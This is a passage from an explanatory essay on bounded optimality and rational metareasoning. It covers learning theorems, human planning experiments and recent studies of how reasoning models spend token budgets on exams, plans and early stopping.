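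An upper limit can also show how far a whole program could be from the best. Lin and colleagues compare the average cost of an agent's starting policy with the cost of the best policy if planning added no cost. On one grid these were 119.4 and 66, so no way of timing its thinking could reduce the agent's costs by a factor of more than about 1.8. The unlimited ideal is therefore useful even to people who reject it as a standard. In the example with three rules, an agent that always knew the deadline would average 0.37, so r₁r₂, which averages 0.25, is at most 0.12 below the best program. We can work this out without testing any other programs. The limit can be loose, since the actual shortfall of r₁r₂ is zero.

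### Learning a program that is close to the best

A designer can get close to the best program without identifying it. Under Russell and Subramanian's learning theorem, a designer who learns the rules and their qualities from examples loses at most ε + 2ε_q. Here ε bounds the error in each learned rule, and ε_q bounds the error in each estimate of quality. For any one rule, these bounds fail with probabilities of at most δ and δ_q, respectively.

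The proof compares three programs. The first is the best program, l_opt. The second, s, replaces each rule in l_opt with the learned rule that has the same running time. The third, l, is the program the designer judges best from the estimates.

1. V(s) is at most ε below V(l_opt), because a program's value is a weighted average of the qualities of its rules.
2. The estimated value of s is at most ε_q below V(s).
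3. The designer chose l, so its estimated value is at least as high as that of s.
4. V(l) is at most ε_q below its own estimate.

Adding up the losses in steps 1, 2 and 4 gives the limit of ε + 2ε_q.

Suppose ε is 0.01, ε_q is 0.02 and the deadline is known. The best possible rule has a quality of 0.71, and the learning algorithm finds one with 0.70. It also finds a faster rule with a quality of 0.67. If the designer estimates the slower rule's quality at 0.68 and the faster one's at 0.69, they will choose the faster one and lose 0.04 compared with the best possible rule. The theorem allows a loss of up to 0.05.

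Russell and Subramanian give the probability of success as more than 1 − m(δ + δ_q), where m is the number of rules in the best program. If m is 2 and both δ and δ_q are 0.01, this lower bound is 96%. But the proof also depends on accurate estimates for any other rules the designer's program may contain, so it is safer to set m to the total number of candidate rules. With three candidates, the probability is at least 94%.

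The guarantee requires a lot of data. For scores between 0 and 1, estimating one rule's quality to within 0.02 with 99% probability takes about 6,600 episodes by a standard formula, and halving the error takes four times as many. The theorem also assumes that the designer knows the running times and the probabilities of different deadlines, and it covers only lists of rules from the chosen language. Russell and Subramanian present it mainly to illustrate how learning can converge on a bounded optimal program.

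### Why it is easier to show that a program is not optimal

To prove that a program l is optimal, we have to show that V(l) ≥ V(l′) for every program l′ the machine can run, but a single l′ with V(l′) > V(l) proves that it isn't. In the example with three rules, r₂ alone does better than r₃ alone, so r₃ alone is not optimal. Proving that r₁r₂ is optimal requires a comparison with every other program, or a theorem that rules some of them out.

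The problem that Rich and colleagues study has a similar asymmetry. We can check that a given fast decision procedure reaches the minimum score by running it in each listed situation, but there may be no quick way to confirm that no fast procedure reaches that score.

Proofs of optimality are also easier to overturn than proofs of suboptimality. If we discover that the machine can run more programs than we thought, one of them may be better than the program we proved optimal, such as the mail sorter's best sequence of networks. A program we showed to be suboptimal remains so, because the better one is still available.

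A fair comparison keeps the machine, the tasks and the utility function the same, and it includes everything the rival program needs. If the rival looks up stored answers, they have to fit in the machine's memory. If it decides how long to think, the time spent deciding counts. The mail sorter's sequence of networks would not be a fair rival to a single network on a chip that could hold only one. The rival also can't have information that the original program lacked, such as the test answers.

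Bounded optimality compares finished programs, so the time it took to find the rival program doesn't count, but it does matter if we want to criticise the designer. A program can be suboptimal even though no designer could reasonably have been expected to find a better one.

The measured difference must also be too large to be plausibly due to chance. Suppose one program sorts 80% of 1,000 letters correctly and a rival sorts 82% of another 1,000. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 percentage points, so the rival may be no better. With 10,000 letters each, the standard error is about 0.6 points, and the same difference is convincing evidence that the rival is better.

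Trying many rivals makes a false refutation more likely. If we test 100 programs that are all really 80% accurate, each on its own 1,000 letters, the highest score will typically be about 83%. The evaluator should therefore retest the top scorer on new letters.

### How close people come to the best way of planning

If a task is simple enough, researchers can compute the best metalevel policy and compare it with what people do. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) did this in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*. In their first experiment, 95 people moved a cartoon spider through a web, making three moves per trial. Every location hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, participants could click on a location to reveal its value, but each click delayed them by three seconds. They could click only on locations next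 to the start or next to a revealed location.

The clicks stand in for planning steps that people would normally do in their heads. The researchers could therefore describe planning as a Markov decision process, with over four billion possible patterns of revealed values, and compute the best policy for any cost per click. They couldn't observe how costly each participant found a click, so they fitted that cost to the participant's behaviour in some trials and tested the predictions on the rest.

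The highest average score that a policy can achieve with a given average number of clicks doesn't depend on these fitted costs. Participants scored 0.92 points less than the maximum for their average number of clicks, and 4.94 points more than they would have by clicking at random.

The best policy in this task resembles best-first search, which always looks further along a route that currently seems best. Participants did this with 81.5% of their clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. Overall, the optimal model predicted the clicks better than any of the 48 heuristic models the researchers tried. The result was closer for individuals, with the optimal model fitting 45 participants best, some version of best-first search fitting 41, and other models fitting 9.

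People also changed their strategy to suit the task. In a second experiment, with 298 participants, the researchers varied where the large gains and losses were. People tended to compare the first steps of several paths when the large amounts were at the start, and to follow one path all the way when they were at the end. The optimal policy changes in the same way, which is good evidence that participants weren't just applying one fixed heuristic.

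Participants still differed from the optimal policy in some ways. When deciding whether to stop, they paid too little attention to the gap between the best route and the next best. In a third experiment, which let them click anywhere, they preferred to work forwards from the start. When large values were equally likely at every location, 92.4% of their clicks were on locations they could have reached by working forwards, compared with 75.5% for the optimal policy. This preference did little harm, because a policy that only works forwards scores nearly as well as the optimal one. In a fourth experiment, about planning a road trip, the optimal model predicted people's choices best only after the researchers added a preference for working forwards to all the models.

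Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may have other cognitive limits that the model leaves out. The display also kept every revealed value visible, so the experiments show little about how well people plan when they have to remember the values themselves.

The missing 0.92 points don't yet show that participants used a suboptimal program, because the optimal policy takes account of billions of possible patterns and a human brain may be unable to run it. Best-first search with a good stopping rule is a fairer comparison, since it is simple and comes close to the maximum score in the first experiment. If the same people learned this strategy and then scored more with the same number of clicks and no extra mental effort, that would show they could have planned better before.

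## How current reasoning models spend computation, and what each standard says of it

A reasoning model that has to answer several questions within one token budget must choose which ones to use its tokens on. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven models exams of this kind. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given and often ran out of tokens before the end. The number of points each question was worth had little effect on how they used their tokens.

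### One token budget for a whole exam

Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 maths problems from the Omni-MATH collection, with a point value beside each problem. Fan and colleagues built 50 exams of each length and used the same exams for every model. Each model received the whole exam and was told its budget, then wrote one continuous piece of reasoning that had to fit within that budget. It gave its answers in a separate turn, which didn't count towards the budget. The prompt didn't prescribe an order, so a model could skip a question or come back to it later.

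Five of the models have open weights: two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and three sizes of Qwen3. The other two were previews of DeepSeek-V4 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

To see why the choice of questions matters, suppose a model has 5,000 tokens for these three:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4,000 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 2,000 | 5 |
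| 3 | 12 | 3,000 | 4 |

A model that starts with question 1 earns 4 points and has 1,000 tokens left, which is too few for either of the others. If it skips question 1, it can answer the other two and earn 22 points.

Fan and colleagues measured how closely a model's effort followed each question's position, difficulty and point value. The table shows rank correlations averaged over the seven models. A correlation of 1 means two rankings match perfectly, −1 means one reverses the other, and 0 means they are unrelated.

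| Correlation between | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens and position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Order of work and position in the exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Order of work and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Later questions got fewer tokens, especially in long exams. Harder questions got more, but this link weakened as the budget per question shrank. Fan and colleagues infer that the models keep going once they have started a hard question, rather than setting tokens aside for it in advance. On exams with 20 questions, the five open models did substantial work on only 40% of the questions on average, and V4 Flash on 23%.

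A model could still do well if it worked on the right questions. To test this, Fan and colleagues ran each question on its own with up to 40,960 tokens. They divided each question's point value by the number of tokens the model used, counting wrong answers as zero. They then compared the questions a model had worked on in the exam with the same number of questions with the highest value per token. If a model works on six of ten questions, a random choice of six would include 60% of the best six on average.

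With 10 questions, random point values and the easiest questions first, the average overlap with the best questions was 0.59, the same as chance. The overlap with the earliest questions was 0.76. About 32% of all reasoning tokens went to questions that the same model had also failed with the large budget.

None of the models is perfectly rational, since an unlimited reasoner would solve every problem. The highest average score any open model reached, under any order and scoring scheme, was 41.9% of the available points. But that shortfall reflects both weak maths and poor allocation, so it is a poor measure of how well the models used their tokens.

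Under rational metareasoning, the 32% is hard to judge. The failures weren't known in advance, and one failed attempt doesn't prove that a model would always fail, so spending some of those tokens may have been a reasonable risk. Ignoring the point values is harder to excuse, because reading them takes almost no computation. If two questions look equally hard, a token spent on a 12-point question should gain four times as much as one spent on a 3-point question. Because the prompt gave no running count of the tokens used, running out unexpectedly may be excusable, but starting with the wrong question is not.

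Answering questions in the order they are printed can lose many points. Fan and colleagues also gave four of the models exams in which each question asked what a short Python function would return. The budget was 3,000 tokens, and a typical question took about 1,000 when a model answered it alone, so a model had room for only about three of 20 questions and had to leave the rest blank. The models followed the printed order almost perfectly (0.99), and their effort was almost unrelated to the points (0.02). If point values are random whole numbers from 1 to 15, the first three questions are worth 24 points on average, while the three most valuable are worth about 42.

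### Planning prompts and hard questions first

Fan and colleagues added two sentences to the prompt, pointing out that questions differ in difficulty and asking the model to plan its token use. On 20-question exams, this increased the share of questions that the open models did substantial work on from 40% to 54%, and reduced the share that got no tokens from 51% to 32%. Telling the models that they could skip questions helped less, and suggesting that they recheck their answers didn't help.

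The models spread their tokens more widely but didn't choose better questions. The open models still largely followed the printed order (0.60, down from 0.64), and the correlation between their effort and the points fell from 0.16 to 0.08. V4 Pro followed the printed order more closely than before. Reaching more questions raises the score only if the extra questions are worth attempting, so these figures don't establish that the planning prompt is a better program.

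The order of the questions had a clearer effect on scores. In one version of the exams, easier questions earned more points, so the best strategy was to start with them. The two V4 models tended to follow the printed order even when the hard questions came first, and Flash then scored 16 percentage points lower, and Pro 19 points lower, than when the easy questions came first.

The open models mostly scored about the same whether the easy or the hard questions came first. Qwen3-32B tended to work backwards through the hard-first exams, with a correlation of −0.25 between its order and the printed one. It scored 40.7% on those exams and 38.7% on the easy-first ones. So not every language model has to follow the printed order, though some habitually do.

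The V4 models clearly fall short of bounded optimality on the hard-first exams, if we treat the weights as the machine and the prompt and surrounding software as the program. The point values in these exams reveal which questions are easy, so a few lines of code could sort the questions from most to fewest points before passing them to the model. This would turn a hard-first exam into an easy-first one and recover the 16 to 19 points, without extra reasoning tokens or hidden information. The original program is therefore not the best one for these exams. The same code might do harm on exams where harder questions earn more points, because it would put the hardest ones first.

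This verdict is a criticism of whoever wrote the program. Applying rational metareasoning to the model's own thinking leads to a criticism of the model, which could itself have read the points and started with the easy questions. Both criticisms can be right, since either change would have raised the score.

### Does an equal split refute the model?

Fan and colleagues also compared the exam with a simple rule that divides the budget equally among the questions. Under this rule, each question got its own prompt and, with 20 questions, a twentieth of the tokens. In this comparison, harder questions earned more points and the questions came in random order.

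| Questions | Exam score minus equal-split score (percentage points) | Models that did better in the exam |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.6 | 4 of 7 |
| 10 | −0.4 | 3 of 7 |
| 20 | −5.0 | 0 of 7 |

Giving each question its own prompt changes how the tokens are divided, but it also removes 19 other problems and a long stretch of earlier reasoning from the model's context. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that this removes interference between questions, so some or all of the 5.0 points could come from the cleaner context. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the models should have divided their tokens equally in the long exams.

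Whether the equal split is a better program on the same machine depends on what the machine includes. An operator who can open as many conversations as they like can run the equal split with the same weights and no more reasoning tokens. For that operator, it is better for exams with 20 questions but not for exams with 5. If exams with 5, 10 and 20 questions were equally common, always splitting would gain 0.9 percentage points on average, while splitting only those with 10 or 20 would gain 1.8.

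If the machine is the model inside a single conversation, it can't run this program because it can't clear its own context, so the comparison doesn't show that the model allocated its tokens badly. A fairer test would keep all the questions in one conversation and move the model to the next question once it had used an equal share of the tokens. A higher score would show that the allocation was at fault. If the score didn't rise, the crowded context would be the likelier cause.

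An equal split isn't good metareasoning either, since it ignores how many points each question is worth and how hard it is. A model that used this information well should score higher than one that splits its computation equally, at every exam length, unless the crowded context cancels out the benefit.

### Plans made before solving

*TRIAGE* (Al Nazi and Roy Dipta, 2026) tests planning separately from solving. A model sees about 30 problems and gets half as many tokens as it used on all of them in an earlier run. Before attempting any, it has to list the problems it will try, in order, with a number of tokens for each. *TRIAGE* scores this plan without running it, using the earlier run's record of whether the model solved each problem and how many tokens it used on each.

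Their main measure is

efficiency = (plan's score − random score) / (best score − random score).

Suppose a random order would solve 8 problems on average and the best possible plan would solve 14. A plan that solves 11 has an efficiency of 0.5, and a plan that solves 5 has an efficiency of −0.5.

They tested 20 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1, in 30 configurations on maths, science, coding and other expert questions. Each plan got two scores. In the first score, the planned token amounts were only advisory, so each problem used as many tokens as in the earlier run. The average efficiency was 0.10, barely better than a random order. In the second score, the amounts were binding, and a problem counted only if its planned amount covered its earlier use. The average fell to −0.60.

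The models had given 80% of their chosen problems too few tokens, typically about a quarter of what the earlier run had used. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta kept the same problems in the same order but divided the budget equally among them, they closed 57% of the gap between the two scores.

The figure of −0.60 probably makes the models look worse than they are. The random score always comes from the advisory rule, so a negative efficiency under the binding rule doesn't mean a planner with random token amounts would have done better. The prompt asked the model to estimate the tokens each problem would take but didn't warn that it would lose the problem if its estimate was too low. A model may also be able to solve a problem with fewer tokens than it used before. When Al Nazi and Roy Dipta asked GLM 5.1 to solve its chosen problems within the token amounts it had planned, its accuracy on them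 rose from 8.8% to 17.1%, though it kept to the limit only 16% of the time.

The best possible plan requires knowing in advance which problems the model will solve and how many tokens each will take. The models missed about half of the score this plan would achieve under the advisory rule and nearly nine tenths under the binding one. Rational metareasoning requires only that a model make good use of what it can estimate. The models knew a little about how many tokens problems would take. In a separate test with only problems they had solved before, they put the problem that needed fewer tokens first 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a random order.

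The equal split is a fairer comparison here than in the exam, because only the token amounts change. Under the binding rule, adding a few lines of code to replace the model's amounts with equal ones improves the program. The same code makes no difference under the advisory rule, because the amounts have no effect.

A model that plans poorly may still manage its tokens well once it starts work. In the exam, a model could give up on a question that turned out to be hard, whereas a model in *TRIAGE* had to commit to its plan before learning anything. Being able to adjust matters because, as in the earlier example with two computations, the best policy may run the second only if the first gives a good result. Only the three Qwen3 models took both tests, so the two skills are hard to compare directly.

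Longer reasoning usually made models more accurate, but it didn't consistently improve their plans. It did help them recognise unanswerable questions. Ten models that planned both with and without extended reasoning left out 47% of these questions with it and 26% without it.

### Rewarding reasoning that helps

Training can make the price of reasoning part of what a model learns. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a training reward on the value of computation. For a question x with correct answer y, the reward for a piece of reasoning z is

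R = log π(y | z, x) − log π(y | x) − γ · l(z).

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives the correct answer without reasoning, and π(y | z, x) is the probability of the correct answer after the reasoning z. The reasoning has l(z) tokens, and γ is the penalty for each token.

Suppose the penalty is 0.5 per 100 tokens. On a hard question, 200 tokens of reasoning raise the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.9. The benefit is log(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 and the penalty is 1.00, so the reward is 0.50. On an easy question, 100 tokens raise the probability from 0.90 to 0.95. The benefit is only 0.05 and the penalty is 0.50, so the reward is −0.45.

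The model writes four pieces of reasoning for each question, and De Sabbata and colleagues keep those that score above the average for that question. They train the original model on these and repeat the process five times. They compare this method with STaR, a similar method that keeps all reasoning leading to a correct answer, regardless of length.

| Model | Training method | Accuracy | Average tokens |
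|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy are within the margins of error, but the number of tokens fell by 23% for the smaller model and 32% for the larger one. If we treat the untrained network as the machine and its weights as the program, this is good evidence that the weights from STaR are not optimal when token use counts against a program. Other weights on the same network were about as accurate with fewer tokens, so this conclusion doesn't depend on how many tokens a correct answer is worth. Perfect rationality doesn't take token use into account, so the two methods are hard to tell apart by that standard.

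The reward also differs from the value of computation, because a computation has value only if it might change what the agent does. Suppose reasoning raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.6 to 0.9. A model that always gives its most likely answer would have been right anyway, so the reasoning gained nothing, but the benefit in the formula is still 0.41. The method can therefore reward a model for becoming surer of an answer it would have given without thinking.

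The reward also uses the correct answer, which the model doesn't have when it decides how long to think, so it has to learn which kinds of question usually benefit from reasoning. There is some evidence that the trained models did learn this, because they wrote much less on questions they could already answer directly. But both models are small and date from 2024, and neither was a reasoning model before this training.

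### Stopping a line of reasoning early

Researchers use the word "overthinking" for reasoning that continues after it has stopped being useful. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026) give an example in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*. Two people's ages are in the ratio 7:11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old the older person will be in ten years. Qwen3-32B reasoned for 1,060 tokens. Dong and colleagues took copies of its unfinished reasoning at several points and asked for an answer each time. At first the answer was 99, the person's present age. It was 112 after 256 tokens, 119 after 384, and the correct 109 after 512 and at every later point.

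The second half of this reasoning didn't change the answer, but that doesn't make it irrational. The model's answer had changed three times in the first 512 tokens, so it was reasonable to expect that it might change again. To call the extra reasoning a mistake, we would need to show that the model could have predicted that 109 would be its final answer.

Dong and colleagues compared two ways of stopping a model's reasoning early. A static budget cuts off reasoning on every question after the same number of tokens. A learned rule takes a provisional answer from the model at up to 14 points and estimates whether it is safe to stop, using features such as the model's confidence and how long the answer has stayed the same. Both methods had to pass a statistical test designed to keep losses to at most 5% of all questions, where a loss is a question the model would have answered correctly if it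 had finished.

Across 15 combinations of model and benchmark, the static budget saved 20.5% of tokens on average and the learned rule saved 22.7%. On maths problems with free-form answers, the learned rule saved 10 to 17 percentage points more than the static budget with the two Qwen3 models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, the static budget saved 4 to 14 points more than the learned rule. The models got 18% to 41% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong even with full reasoning, and stopping early on those questions does not lower accuracy.

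Whether early stopping is rational depends on how much tokens are worth relative to correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-32B reasoned for about 930 tokens on average and got 96.8% right. The learned rule saved about 470 of these tokens but lowered accuracy to 93.9%, so stopping early is better only if 1,000 tokens are worth more than about 0.06 of a correct answer. On MATH-500, a set of harder problems, the rule saved the same model about 1,030 tokens and lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, so the threshold is about 0.023. If 1,000 tokens are worth 0.04 of a correct answer, it is better to use the learned rule on MATH-500 and let the model finish on GSM8K. Under perfect rationality only the answers count, so letting the model finish is better on both.

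Interrupting the model to apply the learned rule can also cost money, because some providers charge again for all the earlier text each time an operator asks for a provisional answer. On the maths problems with Qwen3, the learned rule with 14 stopping points lost its advantage once repeated tokens cost about 3% to 8% as much as new ones. Similarly, reading the label in the three-rule example helped if it took one second but not if it took two.

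A stopping rule that suits one set of tasks may also be unsafe on another. When Dong and colleagues calibrated stopping rules on one benchmark and used them on another, 18 of 44 pairs exceeded the 5% limit. Recalibrating on the new benchmark solved the problem. An operator who claims that a stopping rule is close to optimal should therefore say which questions it was chosen for.

### Why confidence is not the value of further thought

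Many stopping rules end computation when the model seems confident. *AERA* (Wang, Tsang and Qian, 2026) shows why this can be a mistake. The researchers used a version of Qwen2.5-7B that answers a question many times and combines the responses into one answer. They checked the combined answer after 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 responses. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they examined 792 steps from one checkpoint to the next.

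| Before the step | Correct after it | Wrong after it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 250 | 14 |
| Wrong | 42 | 486 |

Further computation corrected 42 wrong answers and made 14 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 28 in 792 steps. Each step therefore added about 0.035 correct answers on average, before accounting for the resources it used. This is consistent with the theory of metareasoning, which allows a computation to do harm sometimes as long as it helps on average.

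Confidence didn't reliably distinguish these cases. In 6 of the 14 steps that changed a correct answer to a wrong one, agreement among the responses went up. Low confidence wasn't a good reason to continue either, because in most of the steps that started from a wrong answer, adding responses left it wrong.

Whether a model should keep computing depends on how much its answer is likely to improve, and its current confidence is only indirect evidence of that. The earlier chess program's evaluation of who was winning was uncertain, but another second of search had little to offer.

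Wang and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict whether a wrong answer will be right at a later checkpoint. The system stops when the predicted probability falls below a threshold. Dong and colleagues similarly changed their rule's training target from whether the current answer was correct to whether stopping was safe. This increased its savings by 4 to 10 percentage points on maths with the Qwen3 models, though the older target did better in three of their 15 combinations.

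In a test on 300 new GSM8K questions, Wang and colleagues' system scored 92.6% with an average of 4.4 responses per question. Always using 128 responses scored 93.0%, so the system used 96% fewer tokens for almost the same accuracy. But a rule that always stops after four responses scored 92.5%, and its difference from the trained system could easily be due to chance. These results are strong evidence that 128 responses are too many for these questions if tokens have any significant price, but they are not evidence that the trained system is a better program than the simple rule.

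On GPQA, a simpler method that stops when one answer has a large enough lead did better overall than Wang and colleagues' system once both had been calibrated in the same way. Their system did much better on the 16 questions where further responses changed a correct answer to a wrong one (69% against 37%). But that is a small sample, and the researchers could identify those questions only afterwards, using the correct answers.

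Here rational metareasoning and bounded optimality can favour different systems. Wang and colleagues' system tries to estimate whether further computation will help, which is the right thing to estimate under rational metareasoning. The simpler method uses only the current responses. But if the estimates are noisy, the simpler method can score higher, and bounded optimality then favours it because it judges systems only by their results.

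### Choosing a thinking mode in advance

Before they begin, some models choose how much to reason. Dong and colleagues describe AdaptThink, which uses reinforcement learning to teach small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to skip reasoning on easy questions. They also describe MARM, a medical model that answers directly, after brief reasoning, or after long reasoning.

Suppose a model gets 100 questions, of which 80 are easy and 20 are hard. It answers the easy ones equally well with or without reasoning. On the hard ones, 1,000 tokens of reasoning raise its chance of a correct answer from 20% to 80%. Reasoning for 1,000 tokens about every question takes 100,000 tokens. A model that reasoned only about the hard questions would need 20,000 and lose no correct answers. If it misjudges one question in ten of each kind, it reasons about 18 hard questions and 8 easy ones. It then uses 26,000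 tokens and loses 1.2 correct answers on average. This is better than always reasoning if 1,000 tokens are worth more than about 0.016 of a correct answer.

Under rational metareasoning, skipping reasoning on one of the two misjudged hard questions may have been reasonable if the question looked easy. Bounded optimality requires a comparison with other programs, including one that starts to reason about every question and stops if the question proves easy. Such a program misjudges difficulty less often but uses some tokens to assess it.

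Wang and colleagues tested a similar one-time choice. After the first four responses, this version of their system had to predict how many responses the question needed in total, and it couldn't revise that prediction. It usually stopped at four and was substantially less accurate than the version that decided again after each batch. That result concerns the number of separate responses, not the length of one piece of reasoning, so it may not apply to AdaptThink.

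None of these five studies tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or the other leading models of autumn 2026. The strongest models in the exam were the DeepSeek-V4 previews, and many of the models in *TRIAGE* were small or inexpensive versions. We therefore can't assume that the newest models ignore point values or underestimate their token use to the same degree.

On ARC-AGI-3 with the Provider Adapter harness, turning Astra's reasoning effort down from maximum to "none" lowered its score by only 1.9 points. Perfect rationality favours maximum effort because the score is higher. Under the other two standards, maximum effort is justified only if the extra 1.9 points are worth more than the additional computation, and someone who needs only a good score on these games could reasonably set the effort to "none".
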